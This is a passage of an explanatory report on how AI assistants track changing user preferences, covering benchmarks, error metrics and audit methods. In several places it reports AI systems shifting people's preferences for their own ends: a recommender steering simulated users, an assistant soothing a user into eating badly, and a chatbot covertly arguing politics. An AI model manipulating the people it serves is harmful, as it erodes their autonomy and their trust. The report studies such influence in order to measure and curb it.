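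In a direct reply, Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence as unavoidable and want to limit it. They would cap the conflict, added up over time, between a person's short-term wants and her longer-term goals and values. They would also cap how much she would object to the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. Their proposal includes safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs, and it would depend heavily on them, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. The proposal is a sketch, and someone would still have to choose how much conflict or regret is too much.

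### Detecting a change that the assistant caused

Influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's preferences change with how they would change if the system did nothing. Nobody can observe the second case, so it has to be estimated.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by an overlapping team, made such an estimate for simulated users. The team trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had offered people and what they had picked. The network infers a person's preferences from her history, predicts her next pick, adds it to the history and repeats the process. Developers can use it to simulate how people's preferences would change under a recommender they haven't released.

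The team approximated life without a recommender by simulating one that offers items at random. They then trained a recommender to suit three sets of preferences equally: the person's current ones, her original ones, and those she would have developed with random offers. Including the last two penalizes the recommender for shifting her preferences. Higher scores in the table mean the items suited the preferences better.

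| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences with random offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans one step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner moved the simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and its recommendations no longer suited their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced satisfaction of current preferences by 30%. These recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users. When the team instead trained one on the network's predictions, as a company would have to, the penalty worked almost as well. But the team had designed the test so that a planner would gain by manipulating people, and it is unclear how well the method would predict real people's preferences.

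Because a travel assistant can't book flights at random, its developer could instead compare its users who are new parents with new parents who book for themselves. If those who book for themselves mostly stick with direct flights while the assistant's users go back to connecting flights, the assistant is probably responsible. This comparison works for groups, but one woman may differ from other new parents for her own reasons.

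Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a model's predictions are causing the drift. Their method, CheckerBoard, makes predictions in a fixed pattern, regardless of the right answers, and switches the pattern every 1,000 cases. If the predictions cause the drift, the mix of incoming cases should change in response to the switches. Drift from outside causes shouldn't follow that schedule. CheckerBoard usually detected strong feedback, but it also gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback.

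Each run used 100,000 cases, which the travel assistant would need more than 900 years to collect. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, and it has to run before the loop settles, because a person who has fully adapted is no longer changing. An assistant might be able to use a milder version, listing the direct flight first in some months and the cheapest first in others. If the new mother's choices follow the order of the list, the assistant itself caused part of the preference it has recorded for her.

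### How much assistants change people's views

The best evidence on influence in everyday use comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

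| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Basic income featured in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, since the estimated effect on people who did get a covert argument was still only 0.068. Covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

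The open conversation has one advantage in this comparison, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment, they asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised social media. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

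Other studies confirm that models persuade well when people engage with them on a subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

These results are only partly reassuring about personal assistants. Basic income comes up by chance, but a travel assistant acts on its model of the new mother every time she books a flight. It influences her through what it offers rather than through argument, and Velez and colleagues did not test that kind of influence. Personalisation may also change what people tell an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Those with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the rest,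 so an assistant's model of someone can affect the evidence it later receives about them.

### The diet and the cake

In January, a man asks his assistant to hold him to a diet and refuse any later request for cake, however much he insists. In March, he asks it to order a chocolate cake. Under the default in the previous section, a prohibition stays in force until the principal lifts it. The man is now trying to do that, but he deliberately made this prohibition hard to lift.

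The case for ordering the cake is that the man asking for it will eat it and live with the consequences. He is an adult, and an assistant that overrules him on dessert claims a good deal of authority over his life. But he may no longer want the cake by morning. Kanwal and Tran cite research on *present bias*: people plan to wait for a better outcome while both options are far off, then take the immediate reward once it is available.

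An assistant that always sides with its principal's current self is also rewarded for changing the principal. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who bans unhealthy food and later asks for it. Her assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied.

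The assistant could instead serve the reflective self, meaning what the man would want if he were calm, well informed and had thought it over. Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish "legitimate" changes in people's moral judgements, which an AI system should follow, from others that it might ignore. This approach would discount a craving but let him drop the diet for a good reason. But nobody can consult the reflective self. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such an ideal state of mind. They also doubt that a system could work out from someone's behaviour what they would prefer in that state, since it would need to know which choices were mistakes. The assistant would be guessing, and it could easily present its own opinion about cake as his. Asking him a year later whether he is glad it refused doesn't settle the matter, because a year of refusals may have shaped his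 answer.

The man's earlier self has a strong claim because he foresaw this evening. His instruction was useful only if he couldn't cancel it when tempted, and if the assistant gives in, he loses the ability to bind himself. But a commitment can go out of date like any other entry, and following this one means ignoring the most direct evidence the assistant has. The man's doctor may have told him to stop dieting. If so, by holding him to the old instruction, the assistant would be treating him as Derek's assistant treated the unhappy poet.

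The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of past, present and future selves together, which requires weights and a common scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that if each self reports its own scores, the original Bob can exaggerate his loss to outweigh the conspiracy theorist he became, who can then exaggerate his gain, and so on indefinitely.

The assistant can avoid much of the conflict by agreeing terms with the man in January. It could ask how he wants to be able to end the commitment, and suggest a two-day delay. It would then refuse his request for cake in March, but end the diet two days later if he still wanted that. The delay should distinguish a real change of mind from a craving, which is unlikely to last two days. He could name exceptions that apply immediately, such as medical advice. The assistant should refuse only its own help, leaving him free to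 walk to a bakery.

A delay doesn't help if the assistant itself talked him out of the diet. The assistant should keep a record of what it has recommended and argued for, and check that record before accepting a change as the principal's own. If it spent February telling him that diets don't work, his request in March is weak evidence of what he would have wanted without that influence. The travel assistant's record would show that it had proposed only the cheapest fare for a year, so it has good reason to show the new mother some direct flights before concluding that she no longer wants them.

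## Testing whether an assistant notices

Nobody knows when the new mother stopped minding connections, or whether she really did, so her history can't show how quickly her assistant noticed. To measure this, a developer has to invent users and choose the dates when their preferences change.

### Histories with planted changes

Suppose each invented user has 60 conversations with the assistant over six months and starts out preferring the cheapest fare. The developer writes five versions of each user's history, identical up to the thirtieth conversation.

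| Version | What happens after the thirtieth conversation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated change | She says "I only fly direct now" | Offer direct flights |
| Control for the stated change | She says "My sister only flies direct now" | Keep offering the cheapest fare |
| Implied change | She mentions her new baby, then turns down most connections | Offer direct flights, or ask |
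| Control for the implied change | She mentions her new baby, then goes on booking connections | Keep offering the cheapest fare |
| Exception | She asks for a direct flight for one trip with her elderly father | Offer a direct flight for that trip only |

A system that reacted to every mention of a baby or a direct flight would do well on the two changed versions and fail the others. The controls need to mention the subject as often as the changed versions do, because mentions alone can affect how a model responds. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, found that models followed a preference more reliably when the conversation contained several preferences, even conflicting ones.

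Existing benchmarks already use parts of this design. *HorizonBench* rewrites the same conversations so that users express their preferences more or less explicitly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) pairs each of its 50 dialogues with a control version. *PairPref* (2026) tests exceptions by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing only the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. After testing an exception, a developer should also ask about an ordinary case, such as a routine trip, to check that the assistant hasn't mistaken the exception for a change in the preference.

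The developer should include both direct questions ("Do I still want the cheapest fare?") and indirect ones ("Find me a flight to Rome"), since *STALE* found large differences between them. To measure delay, the developer asks the questions after every conversation from the thirtieth on. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the assistant, because a question about fares might prompt it to reconsider an entry it would otherwise have left alone.

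For some users, a test should plant several changes to the same preference, not just one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave language models a series of similar items and asked for the last. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of earlier items, so going from one to ten reduced it about as much as going from ten to a hundred.

People should also read the histories before any system is tested on them. If a careful reader can't find the change, a system shouldn't be marked wrong for missing it. For *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, two annotators read 112 sessions and judged that the user's reactions conveyed the intended preference in 99.3% of them. The control histories, in which nothing is meant to change, need the same check in case readers see a change there.

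### Five measures

**Detection delay** runs here from the planted change, τ, to the first answer that takes it into account, *a*. Over all changed histories *i*,

detection delay = average of (*a*ᵢ − τᵢ)

Systems miss some changes entirely, and leaving those misses out of the average delay makes the systems look better than they are. A system that notices three of ten changes within a week and misses the rest would have a shorter average delay than one that notices all ten after a month. Reporting the median delay, with each miss counted as longer than the test, is safer.

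**False-alarm rate** comes from the histories without a lasting change:

false-alarm rate = false alarms / total months of unchanged history

**Old-value share** measures how often an outdated entry still affects what the assistant does:

old-value share = answers that rely on the old value / all answers about changed preferences after the change

**Wrongful-drop share** is the equivalent for entries that are still right:

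wrongful-drop share = valid entries the assistant stopped using / all valid entries

An assistant can also lose a valid entry gradually as it updates its memory. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) measures this loss as the best accuracy a system has reached on a task minus its accuracy after *t* more memory updates, averaged over tasks. If an assistant answers questions about a nut allergy correctly every time in January and 70% of the time in December, the loss is 0.30. For this purpose, the average should include only preferences that haven't changed, because a system ought to get worse at reproducing those that have.

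**Loss to the user** combines the errors according to the harm they do:

loss = *s* · *L*ₛ + *w* · *L*𝓌 + *n* · *c*

Here *s* is the number of decisions based on stale entries, *w* is the number that went wrong because the assistant had dropped a valid entry, and *n* is the number of questions it asked. *L*ₛ, *L*𝓌 and *c* are the penalties for each such decision or question, respectively.

Some systems both miss updates that matter and react to updates that don't, so a single scale from under-reacting to over-reacting can't describe them. *DERELAB* (2026) tested language models on logic problems in which new information sometimes changes the answer. Qwen3-32B kept its first answer in 48% of the conversations where the right answer had changed. It also reacted to 79% of the updates in one class of updates that made no logical difference.

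Overall accuracy does not show whether a model's errors are mostly unnecessary interventions or missed ones. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when to act on a request and when to intervene first, by asking for missing information or relaxing an impossible constraint. In one condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 95.9% of 1,080 cases right. Of its 44 errors, 43 were unnecessary interventions and one was a missed intervention.

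### An eager system and a cautious one

Suppose 1,000 users of a travel assistant have just had a baby, and 7.6% of them now want direct flights. An eager system switches to direct flights for 90% of the users whose preference has changed, but also for 20% of those whose preference hasn't. A cautious system switches for 40% and 2% of these groups, respectively. As before, an unwanted connection costs a user £40 and an unwanted direct flight costs £50. Each user books one flight.

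| | Eager | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bookings among the 76 users who changed | 8 | 46 |
| Wrong bookings among the 924 who didn't | 185 | 18 |
| Total loss | £9,500 | £2,700 |
| Total loss if 500 of the 1,000 had changed | £7,000 | £12,500 |

The eager system is far better for users who have changed, and it would score higher on a test in which half the histories contain a change. Among these new parents, it does more than three times as much harm as the other system, because the users who haven't changed, whom it misjudges more often, far outnumber those who have. At these error rates, it does less harm only if more than 31% of users have changed.

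A developer can still use equal numbers of changed and unchanged histories, which gives a decent estimate of both error rates, and then weight the results by how common change really is:

expected loss = *p* · (loss per changed user) + (1 − *p*) · (loss per unchanged user)

Studies of real people give only rough figures for *p*, so it makes sense to report the loss for several values of *p*. The test also needs many unchanged histories. If a system makes no wrongful switch in 100 of them, its true rate of wrongful switches could still be as high as 3%, which would affect 28 of 924 unchanged users.

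The ranking also depends on whether a system rewrites an entry it suspects is outdated or asks the user about it. Eagerness is a fault when the system rewrites entries, but it can be useful when the system asks. If both systems asked a question costing £2 instead of switching, and users answered correctly, the eager system's loss would fall to about £810 and the cautious one's to about £1,920.

### What the existing tests cover

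LongMemEval, a widely used test from 2024, has 500 questions about long conversation histories. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) uses this test and describes the "knowledge-update" questions as testing whether a system prefers the most recent statement to earlier ones. A memory that only overwrites old values can do that, but it would miss a change that is implied, like the new mother's.

LongMemEval also tests few updates. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) point out that none of its questions involves updates in more than two sessions. Their own benchmark, Memora, simulates ten users for a week, a month or three months. A three-month history averages 1,991 sessions and 1,171 changes to what the system should remember; 18% of those changes are updates and 19% are deletions.

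Memora's score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), takes points off for using outdated memories:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ · (1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of the required valid details that the reply includes, and FAA is the share of the outdated details that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated details divided by the total number of valid and outdated details.

The penalty for using an outdated detail can be too small, because the formula counts details without weighing how much each one matters to the user. For example, suppose a user who has become vegetarian asks for a dinner plan, and the grader checks for four valid details, such as her budget, and one outdated detail, her liking for steak. A plan that gets all four right but includes steak scores 1 − 0.2, or 0.80. A vegetarian plan that overlooks her budget scores lower, at 0.75.

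Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems. The best scores, out of 100, were:

| Task | One week | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering, such as reproducing a to-do list | 71.8 (A-Mem) | 40.8 (A-Mem) |
| Recommending, such as choosing a film | 68.9 (MemoBase) | 53.4 (GPT-5.2) |
| Reasoning, such as working out what is left of a budget | 30.0 (LangMem) | 11.0 (LangMem) |

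The memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, so newer models might well score higher. The pattern in the penalties is more useful than the scores. Out of a maximum of 300 points across all three tasks, outdated memories lowered the memory systems' scores by an average of 18.2 points after one week and 29.5 after three months. For language models reading the history directly, without extra reasoning, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8. The longer histories were too long for these models to read in full, so they lost old and new information alike rather than getting better at forgetting what was outdated. A lower penalty is therefore an improvement only if MPA does not also fall.

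The penalty also changed the systems' ranking. After a month, MemoryOS and A-Mem included more of the required details than a system called Nemori, but they used so many outdated ones that Nemori finished ahead of both. When Uddin and colleagues read 25 faulty recommendations by the best memory system, they traced 16 to outdated memories. Memora's users express each change in conversation, though, so the test doesn't cover changes that an assistant has to infer.

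*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues in which a model must disregard some earlier information and keep the rest. Models did well when nothing interfered with the right answer, but much worse when something did. Models with better recall were not better at disregarding what no longer applied, so a high score on a recall test is no evidence that an assistant will drop a stale entry. ICF-Bench covers only information in the text the model is reading, not the separate memory stores that hold many stale entries.

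Two other benchmarks focus on preferences that users reveal indirectly. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains histories for ten users, built from more than 800 events, and includes questions at several points along the way, which is necessary for measuring delay. Memory systems that linked related conversations identified preferences more precisely than a search of the raw dialogue did, but still had trouble keeping a consistent picture of the user over time and across subjects. PERMA's events either introduce a preference or add detail to one. Users do correct themselves within a conversation, for instance by asking for the biggest conference and then deciding that it is too crowded, but this differs from a preference that lapses after months.

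*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a test that has 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences and varies how openly they express them. Models followed preferences less well when users had only hinted at them and when the history was longer. Performance also fell when the history stayed the same length but more unrelated conversation came after the last hint. A fair test of change should therefore put the same amount of unrelated conversation between the last hint and the question, whether or not the preference has changed. RealPref's users never reverse a preference, so it tests how well a system learns preferences but not whether it stops following outdated ones.

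### Wording and grading

The wording of a test can affect the result as much as the choice of system being tested. Zhao and colleagues had users state a preference, such as a dislike of seafood, and later ask for suggestions. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, GPT-4o respected the preference in restaurant suggestions 7% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence reminding it to consider the user's preferences, the figure rose to 98%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the gap shows that testing what a model does unprompted requires an ordinary request. A prompt that mentions memory or preferences, including a direct question about a preference, acts as a reminder and so measures what the model can do when told to.

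*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) raised the same topics in three ways and found that framing also changes how much weight models give to a user's preference. When asked to argue for a position, every model argued for whichever side the user chose. Models leaned more towards their own opinions when the question was hypothetical, and gave the user's stated preference even less weight when the user wanted advice on a real decision. Most of the questions were matters of opinion, such as public policy, so the effect on flight bookings may be smaller. But a developer who tests only with hypothetical questions could overestimate how closely an assistant will follow its principal on real decisions.

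Guo and colleagues found that models scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions but much closer to chance when they had to judge one option at a time. They suspect that models pick the option that looks different from the rest. For example, if a user dislikes seafood and three of the four restaurants listed serve it, a model could pick the fourth without knowing anything about her. Open-ended requests distinguished between the models best.

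Open-ended answers need a grader, usually another language model. In Memora, three models vote on each detail, and their verdicts agreed with people's 88.3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their grader's verdicts by hand and found 5% wrong. That sounds good enough, but it can swamp a rare error. If an assistant wrongly drops 2% of valid entries and the grader gets 5% of cases wrong in each direction, it will report 6.8%. People should check a random sample of verdicts, so that the developer can estimate the grader's errors and correct for them:

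true rate = (reported rate − grader's false positives) / (1 − false positives − false negatives)

With the figures above, this is (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 2%.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) searches the output for exact strings instead of using model graders. This gives the same result every time and works well for checking whether a deleted address is still in memory. It works poorly for practical requests because a reply can rest on an outdated assumption without stating it, as with the plans for a weekend around Seattle.

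Comparisons between systems may be reliable even when grading problems make the absolute scores doubtful. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, two scoring methods gave identical scores to only 65.3% of 7,996 answers, but both ranked the same memory system first with every language model.

### The shortage of real histories

All these histories are synthetic. Uddin and colleagues explain that real ones would require users' consent, careful handling of private data and months of manual annotation. They regard Memora as a lower bound on the difficulty of tracking real users, who also change without saying so and contradict themselves.

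A three-month Memora history contains about 22 conversations and nearly five updates or deletions a day. Many of these changes concern errands and expenses, but few people give an assistant that much to keep up with. Memora could therefore be harder than real use in this respect and easier in others. Because change is so common in these histories, a developer who tunes a system on them may also end up with one that infers change too readily.

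Some changes, such as a change of address, have a known date, so a developer can check when the assistant stopped suggesting restaurants in the old city. To date changes in taste, volunteers could answer a short survey every two weeks, as the participants in the *HorizonBench* study did, while using the assistant normally. If a preference changes between two surveys, the midpoint is at most a week from the true date. That is accurate enough to test a detector that takes five weeks to notice a change, but not one that takes a day. The survey answers have to stay out of the assistant's memory because they would reveal the change.

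Some users also supply the date of a change months later, with a remark like "I haven't eaten meat since June". With their permission, a developer can replay the earlier conversations and see when a detector would have raised an alarm. Users who eventually mention a change may not be typical.

### Monitoring after release

Once an assistant is in use, its logs show how often people reject, correct or edit what it does, and how often they delete an entry. The logs can also reveal software faults. If the assistant normally retires 2% of entries a month and that rate doubles on the day of an update, the update is probably the cause.

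Logs are much less useful for finding stale entries that nobody has complained about. A fall in corrections may mean that the memory has improved or that people have stopped bothering to correct the assistant. And if the assistant has changed what its principals choose, their acceptance of its suggestions will look like success.

The remedy is a periodic audit in which users mark entries as "right", "was right but isn't now", "never right" or "it depends". The second answer identifies stale entries, and the third points to a fault in how the assistant records things. The developer should pick entries at random, because an audit of only the entries the detector already suspects would miss the stale ones it fails to detect. The audit should also include retired entries, because some of them will turn out to be valid.

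If 400 users each check one active entry and 36 say that it used to be right but no longer is, the estimated share of outdated entries is 9%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The true share is probably higher, because people often let a wrong statement about themselves pass, as the German households did with the false reminder about their benefits. To estimate how often this happens, the developer can show volunteers some plausible false entries, kept out of the assistant's real memory. If the volunteers catch 60% of these, the estimate rises to 15% (9% divided by 0.6). The developer should tell them in advance that some entries may be false, which is fairer to them but will probably make them more careful than usual.

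An audit can also provide the hazard rate that the published studies lack. If 15% of entries have gone stale since users confirmed them six months ago, the monthly rate *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)⁶ = 0.85, which gives about 2.7%. Some of the measured staleness will be response noise, so the developer should ask part of the group again a few days later and see how many marks change. With enough users, the developer can estimate separate rates for budgets, working hours and tastes in food. Each audit needs a new random sample, because earlier participants have already had their entries corrected.
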